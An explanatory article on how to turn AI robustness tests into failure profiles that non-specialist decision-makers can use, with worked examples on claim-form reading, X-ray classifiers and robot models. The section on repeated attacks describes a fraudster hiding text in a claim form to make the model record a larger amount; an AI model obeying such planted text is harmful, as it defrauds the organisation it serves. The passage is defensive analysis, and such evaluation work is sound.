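# Communicating AI robustness findings to non-specialist decision-makers

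## What a robustness finding is and who must act on it

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps a stated level of performance when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. Testers measure it by deliberately blurring images, misspelling questions, bringing in data from another hospital or trying to trick the system, and then counting how often it fails. The people who approve, buy, restrict or withdraw the system often did not run these tests. Many of them are non-specialists, meaning they have no training in machine-learning evaluation, though they may be experts in medicine, law or finance. Communicating robustness findings means giving these people test results in a form they can use to make decisions.

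A good test score does not guarantee good performance in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a model that graded photographs of the eye for signs of diabetic disease. During training, it did as well as certified ophthalmologists. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. The earlier score was correct, but only for better photographs, and a buyer could not have known that from the score alone.

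### From the word "robust" to a claim

In everyday speech a person can call a coffee machine robust and stop there. Freiesleben and Grote argue that the word is hard to put to use until the speaker also names what the thing is robust to. Their definition has four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, usually the system's performance in use. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the lighting. The domain sets out which changes count, and the tolerance sets how far the target may move. A target T is then robust to a modifier M if

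d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D,

where D is the domain, α is the tolerance, Tₘ is the value that the target takes once someone has set the modifier to m, and d is a measure of distance.

The condition "for every m" is strict. A classifier that works under light and heavy blur but fails at one level in between is not robust to blur over that range, even if that level rarely occurs. Freiesleben and Grote point out that uncertainty estimates, by contrast, weight each scenario by its likelihood. A robustness verdict in this strict sense therefore leaves out how often the bad case comes up, which a manager will want to know. The domain also has to have limits, because every model does badly under some conditions and so none is robust to everything.

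*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a literature review and a practitioner survey on what a robustness audit should cover. It uses a more practical unit, the robustness claim, which is a statement that a named system will meet a stated standard under stated conditions. Anyone can write one by answering five questions. The example answers below are invented.

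| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which system? | A chest X-ray classifier, version 3.2, as installed in one hospital |
| Which behaviour? | It flags pneumonia when pneumonia is present |
| Which change? | Blur from patient movement |
| How severe? | Up to level 3 on a five-level scale |
| What standard? | It flags at least 90 of every 100 pneumonia cases |

A robustness finding is a test result compared with such a claim. For example, if the classifier flagged 78 cases in 100 at level 3, its failure rate in that condition is 22%, and the claim that it flags at least 90 is false. If the hospital decided before testing to require 90 for approval, then 90 is its acceptance criterion. Testers usually produce many findings, and a table or chart of the failure rates by condition and severity is called a failure profile.

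A correct result can mislead if any line of the form is left blank. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with its internal reasoning set to the minimum, and they treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Saying only that "GPT-5 is sensitive to typing errors" omits that setting and overstates the finding. The behaviour tested matters just as much, because typing errors affect some tasks more than others. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Qwen models on mathematics problems fell from about 40% to about 27% under 70% typing noise. On the simpler task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's performance barely changed at 10% noise, and even the weaker OLMo models lost less than ten points at the heaviest level. On severity, *CNS-Bench*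 (2025) increased the strength of changes to images step by step. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but under a shift towards cartoon style most occurred around one point on the scale, so a test that stopped just short of that point would have missed most of them.

The standard is the easiest line to get wrong because it can mean either a permitted drop in performance or a minimum level of performance. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that falls from 80% accuracy to 75% when conditions change and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first model more robust, though it ends up less accurate. A hospital that permits a drop of ten points would accept only the first model, while one that requires at least 76% accuracy would accept only the second. Freiesleben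 and Grote's tolerance is a permitted drop, while the acceptance criteria that Owotogbe and colleagues describe include both kinds of standard. A minimum level is usually more useful for deployment decisions because patients are affected by the accuracy that remains after the drop. How high to set it depends on the use, and a tool that supports clinical decisions needs a stricter standard than a junk email filter.

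### Three sources of change

Natural corruption is damage to an input that happens in ordinary use and leaves its meaning unchanged, such as blur in a scan, crackle in a recording or a typing error. Romanou and colleagues added typing errors, stray spaces and rewordings to standard test questions without changing the right answers. Average performance fell by up to about 21%. Typing errors alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models they tested, by roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

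A system can also fail on inputs that have nothing wrong with them if they come from a different population or setting than the data used to develop it. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia partly from incidental marks, such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. Those marks correlated with the diagnosis in the developers' images. If they don't at another hospital, the model is likely to make mistakes there, even on clear scans.

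In a deliberate attack, someone searches for an input that makes the system fail. In another of Freiesleben and Grote's examples, a coloured patch placed in a street scene paralysed a self-driving car's vision system. If only one image in a million would defeat a hospital's system, the hospital can probably ignore the risk of meeting it by chance, but an attacker who finds that image can use it every day.

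A system that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. A model learns whatever patterns predict the answer in its training data, and different changes break different patterns. Blur wipes out fine texture, moving to a new hospital removes the incidental marks, and an attacker can exploit patterns too faint for a person to see. Protecting a model against one of these may therefore leave it vulnerable to the others.

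The largest test of this was on image classifiers. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models through 213 test conditions and compared artificial changes, such as added noise, simulated fog and computed attacks, with new, unaltered photographs. They found "little to no transfer" of robustness from the artificial changes to the natural ones. The exception was that models trained to resist attacks did better than their ordinary accuracy predicted on small differences between neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But among models of one common design (ResNet50), those with this training were on average less accurate on the same frames than those without it, so the training would not have helped a buyer who wanted correct answers.

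These are old models, and later work is more mixed. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial corruptions predict robustness to natural ones much better than others, so whether robustness transfers depends partly on which corruptions are tested. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained medical classifiers to resist attacks and tested them on corrupted images. The training helped in four of five datasets, sometimes a great deal. Accuracy on corrupted retinal scans rose from about 28% to 61%, though on clean scans it fell from about 83% to 73%. The images were small, the corruptions were artificial, and no data from independent sources were tested. The result therefore supports some transfer from attacks to corruptions but leaves open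 what happens in a new hospital.

Even within natural corruption, results differ by type of change. Romanou and colleagues found that the worst misspelling or spacing change lowered GPT-5's score by about 9.3 points and the much smaller Qwen-8b's by 8.5. The worst case of extra characters around the question lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Qwen-8b's by 16.5. A buyer who saw only the first comparison would think the smaller model slightly more robust. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues instead that different harmless changes to a prompt act on language models as largely equivalent noise. That may hold for the tasks it examined, but it is hard to reconcile with the Qwen figures. It also concerns only changes that preserve meaning, not attackers or unfamiliar populations. It is safer to adopt Owotogbe and colleagues' rule that evidence about one type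 of change does not establish robustness to another.

### Who decides, and what they can choose

A decision-maker here is a person with authority to approve, restrict, buy, delay or withdraw a system. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The framework's *Appendix A* describes other roles: product managers, who help to set a system's purpose and requirements; procurement officers, who have the financial or legal authority to acquire systems from outside vendors; and senior leaders and the board of directors, who answer for the organisation as a whole. NIST also advises that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and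 evaluate it, so a result may pass from one group to another at least once before an executive sees it.

Regulators make their decisions from outside the organisation. Once the relevant duties apply, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider in breach of its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The people who act on robustness findings want different things from a test. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) lists such differences. For example, product engineers ask whether the system solves the problem well enough to ship, while compliance staff ask whether the organisation has broken a specific rule.

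Nor is the choice only between yes and no. The options NIST names include recalibration, mitigation and removal, and Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, add the design of a pilot, the threshold for scaling up and the decision to decommission. Suppose again that the X-ray classifier misses too many cases on blurred scans. The hospital could:

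- narrow the use to scanners that rarely produce blur, for which it must know that blur is the trouble and which machines cause it;
- have a radiologist read every blurred scan, for which it must know how many there will be and whether staff can spot them;
- delay until the developer has retrained the model, for which it must know whether a remedy exists and what it costs in accuracy on clear scans;
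- withdraw a system already in use, for which it must know whether the blur in the test resembles the blur on its wards.

A verdict of "not robust" with no further detail supports none of these except perhaps the last, and supports that one poorly. Testing a fixed model and improving it are separate tasks, as Freiesleben and Grote stress, and a failed test does not by itself show how to repair the model.

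### Where communication can fail

To make a choice that follows from the evidence, a decision-maker needs more than the completed claim and the result from the tester. They also need to know how common the tested condition will be in use and what harm a failure there would do, which the tester often does not know. According to *From More to Better* (2026), whether a weakness in a coding assistant should block its launch depends on how often users meet it and how serious the consequences are, though a rare failure can be damaging enough to block a launch by itself.

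Communication of a finding can fail at four points: nobody sends it, or the reader does not understand it, does not believe it, or does not use it. These failures look alike from outside because the system goes ahead as planned in each case, but they need different remedies. A better chart, for example, does not help if the result never left the engineering team.

People fail to pass on findings for structural reasons as well as out of reluctance. NIST observes that those responsible for one stage of an AI system's life often cannot fully see the other stages. For example, a developer who does not know that a hospital plans to use bedside scanners has no reason to pass on the results for blur. Buyers are poorly placed to make up for this. According to Holmes and colleagues, many organisations that adopt AI cannot evaluate it themselves and rely on whatever assessments are available.

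A finding can also mean nothing to the person who receives it. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", where hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Such a figure rarely comes with an explanation of what it is 11% of, which users it applies to, or under which conditions. They argue that more technical detail can add to the ambiguity. They base this argument on earlier research into how experts communicate with lay people, in a paper that promotes their own evaluation method. Experiments would be needed to show whether the argument holds for robustness figures.

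Disbelief is harder to judge because it is sometimes justified. Romanou and colleagues report a common assumption that larger and newer models no longer have the weaknesses found in small ones. Their results for leading models contradict it, so a manager who dismisses a finding for that reason is mistaken. But the results of Taori and colleagues support a manager who doubts that tests with artificial fog predict performance on real roads, and the right response to that doubt is to run a better test.

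Finally, a reader may receive, understand and believe a finding that has no defined role in the decision. To prevent this, *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to state which decisions their results inform and which outcomes would trigger a launch, a redesign or closer monitoring. Without such a link, a bad result may prompt concern but no action. Decision-makers can, however, use a finding and still deploy a system with a known weakness. NIST wants the decision to deploy to rest on relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits. An executive has used the finding if they know how many pneumonia cases the classifier misses on blurred scans, weigh that against a shortage of radiologists and decide to deploy it.

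## Building a failure profile from test results

To build a failure profile, testers choose the test conditions, set severity levels, count the failures and give each count an uncertainty interval. They then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in actual use (the deployment mix).

In an invented example, an insurer is considering a model that reads claim forms and copies the details into a database. A reading counts as right only if every field is correct. The insurer's tester sorts forms into four conditions and runs 200 forms from each through the model.

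| Condition | Failures in 200 | Accuracy | Failure rate | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 8 | 96% | 4% | 2.0–7.7% |
| Faint scan | 24 | 88% | 12% | 8.2–17.2% |
| Phone photograph | 50 | 75% | 25% | 19.5–31.4% |
| Handwritten form | 80 | 60% | 40% | 33.5–46.9% |

### Choosing conditions and severities

The insurer should base its test conditions on the forms it receives. Phone photographs and handwriting cause more errors here than faintness does, but testers may be tempted to choose faintness because it is easier to imitate on a digital scan. Sorting a random sample of last month's forms would show which kinds arrive and how often.

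The conditions must not overlap if their shares are to add up to 100%. A handwritten form that a customer photographed with a phone fits two of the four rows, so the tester needs a rule, such as counting any form with handwriting as handwritten. This prevents double counting but may hide the fact that photographed handwriting is much harder to read than scanned handwriting. If such forms are common, they should have their own row.

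Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for putting an upper limit on the probability that the next case will fail in a way nobody has yet seen. Its simulations draw 3,000 sessions at random from SWE-Chat, a collection of 4,961 sessions with known failure modes, and repeat this 1,000 times to compare the limit with the true probability. A tester who keeps finding kinds of error that appear only once has probably not found every kind. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 random forms and five causes of error turn up exactly once each. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides five by 1,000, which gives a chance of about 0.5% that the next form will reveal a new cause. This estimate does not cover a new form that the insurer introduces next year.

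The failure rate in each row depends on how severe the tested defects were. Suppose the 200 faint scans consist of 80 slightly faint ones with 4 failures, 80 moderately faint ones with 8, and 40 very faint ones with 12. The failure rates are then 5%, 10% and 30%, and the 12% in the table is an average that depends on how many scans of each level the tester included. Equal numbers at each level would have given 15%. An office whose worn-out scanner produces only very faint copies should expect 30%. The tester should therefore define the levels by something measurable, such as the contrast between ink and paper, so that each office can check which levels its own scans fall into.

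### Counting failures and attaching intervals

The model failed on 12% of the 200 faint scans, but another 200 would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

The usual textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

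where p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. It works well with thousands of cases but poorly in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a test has no failures at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the true rate were certain. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

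[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The claim-form table uses Wilson intervals. For clean scans, the textbook formula would give 1.3% to 6.7% instead of 2.0% to 7.7%. The choice makes less difference further from 0% and 100%. In a worked example in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the textbook interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%.

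Either is better than no interval, but most reports give none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If all 200 faint scans came from one scanner, they would share its quirks, and the interval would be too narrow for offices with other scanners. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage. They found that even the standard correction for such clusters gave unreliable intervals in small tests.

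The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. If the claim reader gives the same answer every time it reads the same form, its benchmark accuracy on the 200 faint scans is exactly 88%. But the insurer wants to know how it will perform on next month's faint scans, so it needs the error-rate interval of 8.2% to 17.2%.

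Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of questions. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark can therefore be unclear for the wider population of similar questions. A buyer who compares two systems for reading claim forms on the same 200 forms could pay extra for a difference that disappears on the next 200.

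The NIST report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question alongside the ability of each system. It requires more assumptions but often gives narrower intervals. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about formal logic, but they were more consistent on individual table problems. This distinction would also matter to the insurer. Running each faint scan twice and comparing the results will catch many errors if the claim reader fails at random on about one reading in eight, but it won't help if the reader always fails on the same one in eight scans.

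Even generalized accuracy applies only to cases like those in the test, so a narrow interval for faint scans does not show the insurer how accurate the system is on faint scans of a different form.

### Weighting by the deployment mix

To estimate how often the model will fail in use, multiply each condition's failure rate by its share of the workload and add the results:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.

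Here f₁ is the failure rate in the first condition, w₁ is that condition's share, and the shares add up to 1. The insurer has two offices. Office A receives mostly clean scans, while office B receives many photographs and handwritten forms.

| Condition | Share at A | Errors per 1,000 forms at A | Share at B | Errors per 1,000 forms at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 80% | 32 | 30% | 12 |
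| Faint scan | 12% | 14.4 | 20% | 24 |
| Phone photograph | 6% | 15 | 30% | 75 |
| Handwritten form | 2% | 8 | 20% | 80 |
| Total | 100% | about 69 | 100% | 191 |

The same model makes nearly three times as many errors at office B as at office A. The offices also need different improvements. At office A, clean scans have the lowest failure rate but cause almost half the errors because there are so many of them. Halving the failure rate on handwriting would prevent only 4 errors per 1,000 forms at office A, but 40 at office B.

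The uncertainty in the test results carries over to these totals. For each condition, we multiply the distance from the measured rate to the end of its interval by the condition's share. We then square these figures, add them and take the square root. This gives a range of about 53 to 100 errors per 1,000 forms at office A and 168 to 219 at office B.

These ranges assume that the mix of forms is known, but it is often a guess. Each percentage point that moves from clean scans to handwriting adds 3.6 errors per 1,000 forms. If 10% of office A's forms were handwritten instead of 2%, and the share of clean scans were 8 points lower, its total would rise from 69 to 98. The mix can also change after deployment, for instance if customers start photographing forms instead of posting them.

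The formula also assumes that the failure rates from the test apply in each office. It adjusts for the number of photographs an office receives but not for their quality. If office B's customers have older phones than the people who supplied the test photographs, 191 is too low. A count of errors also doesn't show how serious they are, which may differ between a misspelled street and a wrong payment.

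### One set of results, several headline figures

A headline figure is a single number that summarises a set of results. The claim-form test supports several. A salesperson could quote 96% accuracy, the result for clean scans. A tester who gives the four conditions equal weight would report 79.75%. Weighting the conditions by each office's mix gives about 93% for office A and 81% for office B. A cautious reviewer might report 60%, the result for the worst condition. All of these figures are correct, but each measures something different. The equal-weight average is close to office B's figure only by coincidence, and it would understate office A's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

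Descriptions of a change vary just as much. From clean to faint scans, accuracy falls from 96% to 88%, an absolute drop of 8 percentage points and a relative drop of about 8.3%. Over the same change, the error rate triples from 4% to 12%. A writer can play the problem down by saying that the model keeps more than 91% of its accuracy, or stress it by saying that errors rise by 200%.

Relative change is useful for finding what has gone wrong, since a condition that triples errors probably deserves investigation. But it doesn't show how many errors the condition adds. Errors triple when the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% and when it rises from 4% to 12%, but the first rise adds 2 errors per 1,000 forms and the second adds 80. Stating the failure rates with and without the condition lets readers work out both the relative and the absolute change.

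### When the tests find no failures

Suppose the developer improves the model and it then makes no errors on 300 clean scans. The measured failure rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. If the true rate is f, the probability of 300 correct readings in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1% this is about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the general formula is

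upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The figures below come from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), *R-BED* (2026) and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

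A 1% bound on the error rate still allows up to 1,000 errors in 100,000 clean scans. Rare failures are also easy to miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000. StrongREJECT, a published test with 313 prompts, would find no harmful response from such a model about 73% of the time.

As *R-BED* notes, the formula assumes independent tests drawn from the conditions of actual use. Running one clean scan 300 times would not justify a bound of 1% for all clean scans. Published counts often don't meet this assumption, so they can't go straight into the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' reports and finds that one result comes from repeated runs of a single task, while another counts tasks on which the model had up to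 30 attempts each. It also points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the number of tests or the rounding rule is missing. Three failures in 1,000, for example, also round to 0%.

### When an attacker can try again

Suppose a fraudster hides text in a claim form that tells the model to record a larger amount, and this works on 1% of attempts. That 1% is the attack success rate, the share of hostile attempts that make a system do what it should refuse or ignore. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

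1 − (1 − q)ᵏ,

where q is the success rate of a single attempt. For 100 attempts at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The attempts may not be independent, though. If the model always treats the same form in the same way, and 1% of hidden texts work, a fraudster who sends one text 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. If instead one text in ten works on 10% of attempts and the others never work, the average success rate is still 1%, but a fraudster who picks a text at random and sends it 100 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Trying a new, randomly chosen text each time would bring the chance back to 63%.

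The chance of success also depends on how people react to earlier attempts. A fraudster who learns from each failure can do better than 63%, while an insurer that blocks a sender after five suspicious forms can keep the chance near 5%. If nobody knows how the attempts are related, the figures show only that the chance lies between 1%, the chance of success on a single attempt, and 100%. The upper limit is the sum of the separate probabilities, which *R-BED* takes as the safe limit when their overlap is unknown.

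Readers should ask how a reported attack success rate was calculated, since some developers report how often a single attempt succeeds and others report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

### A published profile of robot models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, built such a profile for seven models that control robots. Each model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a bowl on a plate, and moves a simulated robot. The researchers tested 22 changes that a robot might meet in use, including blurred images, misspelled instructions and delayed commands, each at three levels of severity. Every model attempted 40 tasks five times at each level of each change, for a total of 13,200 attempts, plus 200 with no change.

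The models succeeded on 79% to 97% of attempts without changes and on about 40% to 63% with them. The table shows failure rates for four of the models, calculated from their success rates.

| Model | No change | All changes, equal weight | Strong motion blur | No position readings | One distracting clause in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.0% | 37.3% | 99.5% | 29.5% | 31.0% |
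| TBD-VLA | 4.5% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 5.0% | 42.6% | 47.0% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.5% | 51.4% | 98.0% | 93.5% | 99.5% |

π0.5 has the best average but almost always fails when images are badly blurred. TBD-VLA copes with the blur but almost always fails when it loses the readings of the robot's own position. A warehouse with fast-moving cameras and reliable sensors might therefore do better with TBD-VLA, despite its worse average. Small differences in the table mean little, however. Each of the last three columns rests on 200 attempts per model, so a failure rate of 35% has an interval about 13 points wide, and probably wider because the attempts repeat the same 40 tasks.

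The overall score gives each of the 22 changes equal weight. Ten of them affect vision and two affect the robot's surroundings, so vision makes up nearly half the score. π0.5 ranks first overall but fourth on the vision changes alone. Chen and colleagues say equal weights are a transparent basis for comparison and that a site with frequent communication delays might need different priorities.

Results at each severity level show differences that an average hides. As motion blur increased, π0.5's failure rate rose from 35% to 65.5% and then 99.5%, while TBD-VLA's stayed close to 35%. OpenVLA-OFT failed almost every time with one distracting clause, so a milder version of the test would be needed to find where its failures begin. A higher severity level is not always harder. With one irrelevant object in the scene, π0.5 failed on 24.5% of attempts, but with five it failed on only 7%. Chance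 alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results in this order:

1. success with and without the changes, measured by the same procedure;
2. the ratio of the two, with the original success rate beside it;
3. results for each kind of change, before choosing what to fix;
4. results by severity.

The ratio should be reported alongside the success rates. UniVLA and AVA-VLA, two of the models tested, kept similar shares of their original success, about 50% and 52%. But UniVLA started from 79% and AVA-VLA from 95%, so under the changes AVA-VLA still succeeded about ten percentage points more often.

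Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, usually isn't noticeable to a person, yet it raised π0.5's failure rate from 3% to 25.5% and GR00T-N1.7's from 5% to 38.5%. Either almost any change disrupts these models, or the runs with and without changes differed in some other way, though Chen and colleagues describe the same procedure for both. Until someone settles this, comparisons between the changed conditions are safer than claims about the total loss relative to unchanged runs. Real robots may also behave differently from simulated ones.

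### How the format of a test changes the result

The way testers ask a question can change the measured failure rate even when the content stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five language models the same 220 questions with and without a list of possible answers. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's opinions) and general knowledge, with a small set about AI as a further check. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

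| Subject | Multiple choice | Open answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Absolute and relative changes again give different impressions. In percentage points, the gap for sycophancy is four times the gap for bias. But failures on the bias questions fall by a factor of seven, from 5.7% to 0.8%, while failures on sycophancy fall by less than a third. The top model on sycophancy also changed with the format, from GPT-5.2 with multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 with open answers.

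The gaps combine the effects of format and scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones. They therefore do not show that the models became safer without the answer list. Arawjo's simulations show that uncorrected scores from an AI judge can produce false differences between systems, even when the judge agrees closely with people. One remedy is to have people grade a sample and use their grades to correct the rest. A failure profile should at least state who or what judged an answer a failure.

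Gringras's main experiment tested scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model in many products and may call it several times to complete one task. It compared six models on their own and in three scaffolds, across 60,112 scored responses. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the answers. It lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%. Gringras also expresses this 7.3-point drop as a "number needed to harm" of 14, meaning one extra unsafe response for about every 14 questions. The same calculation for the claim reader gives one extra error for every 12 or 13 forms that are faint instead of clean.

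Part of the loss came from the test itself. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question, the list of possible answers rarely reached the calls that worked on the parts. Gringras put the list back for a sample of 200 questions on truthfulness and bias, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. Adding the list also changed the instructions, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of format from that of splitting the task. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the loss was still 5.6 points without that model.

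The average also hid opposite effects. On sycophancy, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A buyer who read only the average would wrongly conclude that the scaffold made no difference to either model. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold, and advises against using one composite safety score to decide on deployment.

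The insurer faces the same problem if the developer tested its claim reader by asking whether a form said £450 or £540. In use, the model will have to find the amount and write it out without being given options. Before relying on the 96% for clean scans, the insurer should repeat the test with the software and instructions that its staff will use.

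## How a profile can connect testers, operations staff and managers

The insurer's tester knows that the claim reader fails on 40% of handwritten forms. The head of the post room at office B knows that a fifth of the forms arriving there are handwritten. A manager knows, or can find out, what it costs to correct a payment sent to the wrong person. They need all three facts to decide whether the model should read handwriting at all. In theory, a failure profile lets them combine what they know without learning each other's jobs.

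### Cooperation without agreement

In sociology, a boundary object is an artefact that several groups use for different purposes. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, developed the idea from the history of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live. He relied on specimens from amateur naturalists who might know little biology, and from farmers and trappers, some of whom took part for money.

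Grinnell gave collectors a standard form to fill in whenever they caught an animal, along with strict rules for recording the time and habitat. Collectors had to follow the rules carefully, but they didn't need to know any theory. Maps of California worked similarly. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails while the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline, so the two groups were always talking about the same places. Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without consensus if they share objects that are flexible enough to suit each group's work and stable enough for everyone to recognise.

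Like California's outline, the list of conditions in a failure profile is a shared frame to which each group adds its own information. For each condition, the tester adds failure rates and intervals, the post room staff add its share of the workload, and the manager adds costs. They can all fill in the same table even if they disagree about whether the model is any good.

Testers, operations staff and managers have to agree on what the rows mean. Suppose half of office B's handwritten forms are photographs of handwriting. The tester counted these as handwritten, but the post room counts them as photographs. The estimate for office B then falls from 191 errors per 1,000 forms to 176, and nothing in the table looks wrong.

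The comparison with the museum also has two limits. A profile that omits which scanner produced the faint scans leaves out information the offices need, although Star and Griesemer list deleting "local uncertainties" as an advantage of standard forms. Grinnell also had to keep his instructions simple enough for people who were camping in the wilderness and chasing small animals, and post room staff are similarly unlikely to sort their mail into 60 conditions at five levels of severity.

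The evidence is one historical case. Star and Griesemer call it suggestive rather than conclusive, and admit that they tell the director's and sponsor's side more fully than the collectors'. In 2010 Star complained that later writers had reduced the idea to people interpreting the same object differently, and had neglected the working arrangements around it. On her account, a chart does not qualify just because each department reads it in its own way; the departments may simply be misunderstanding each other.

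### Vocabulary, meaning and interests

*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) describes three kinds of boundary that knowledge has to cross between specialised groups. A syntactic boundary exists when groups lack a common vocabulary, a semantic boundary when they mean different things by the same words, and a pragmatic boundary when their interests conflict. The boundaries are nested, so groups negotiating over conflicting interests still need shared words and meanings.

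| Boundary | Example at the insurer | What a table of numbers can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The tester reports a "failure rate" and the post room keeps a log of "rework" | Give one name and one definition for each figure | Very little, while the work stays the same |
| Meaning | The tester counts any wrong field as an error, while the manager pictures a wrong payment | Separate the kinds of error, once someone has noticed the difference | A conversation over real failed forms |
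| Interests | Fewer errors for the claims department mean 500 more forms for office B's staff to read | Show what each side gains and gives up | Negotiation, and someone with the authority to settle it |

Carlile gives a technical specification as one example of a common vocabulary. It works well in stable conditions, but when something new arrives, people have to ask what the right specification is. An organisation's first AI system is new in this sense. Managers used to reviewing clerks may assume that a model that makes few errors on clean forms will also cope with slightly faint ones, as a clerk would.

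Conflicting interests are the hardest to deal with because they can remain even when everyone understands the information. Ariadne's *Limits to Information Transfer*, a guide that draws on Carlile, explains that new knowledge in one field can create problems in another. Office B's manager may understand the 40% failure rate on handwriting and still resist the finding because acting on it would take up staff time, which a clearer chart would not change.

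In *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, Carlile (2004) warns organisations against responding to a conflict of interests by merely passing information along, using jet engines as an example. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost and earning its money from servicing them. It therefore redesigned the engines to be easy to service and gave maintenance staff a way to press for design changes. Its rival Pratt and Whitney recognised that servicing mattered and bought service companies, but it changed neither its engines nor its organisation, and in most cases it lost money when it serviced its own engines.

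This is one industry's history, told to illustrate a framework, and other factors may have contributed to General Electric's success. Carlile's earlier fieldwork, *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, studied four departments that depended on each other to make a high-volume product. That is closer to the insurer's position, but it did not test failure profiles either. The lesson still seems sound, and it means that the head of the post room needs a say in the decision as well as a copy of the table.

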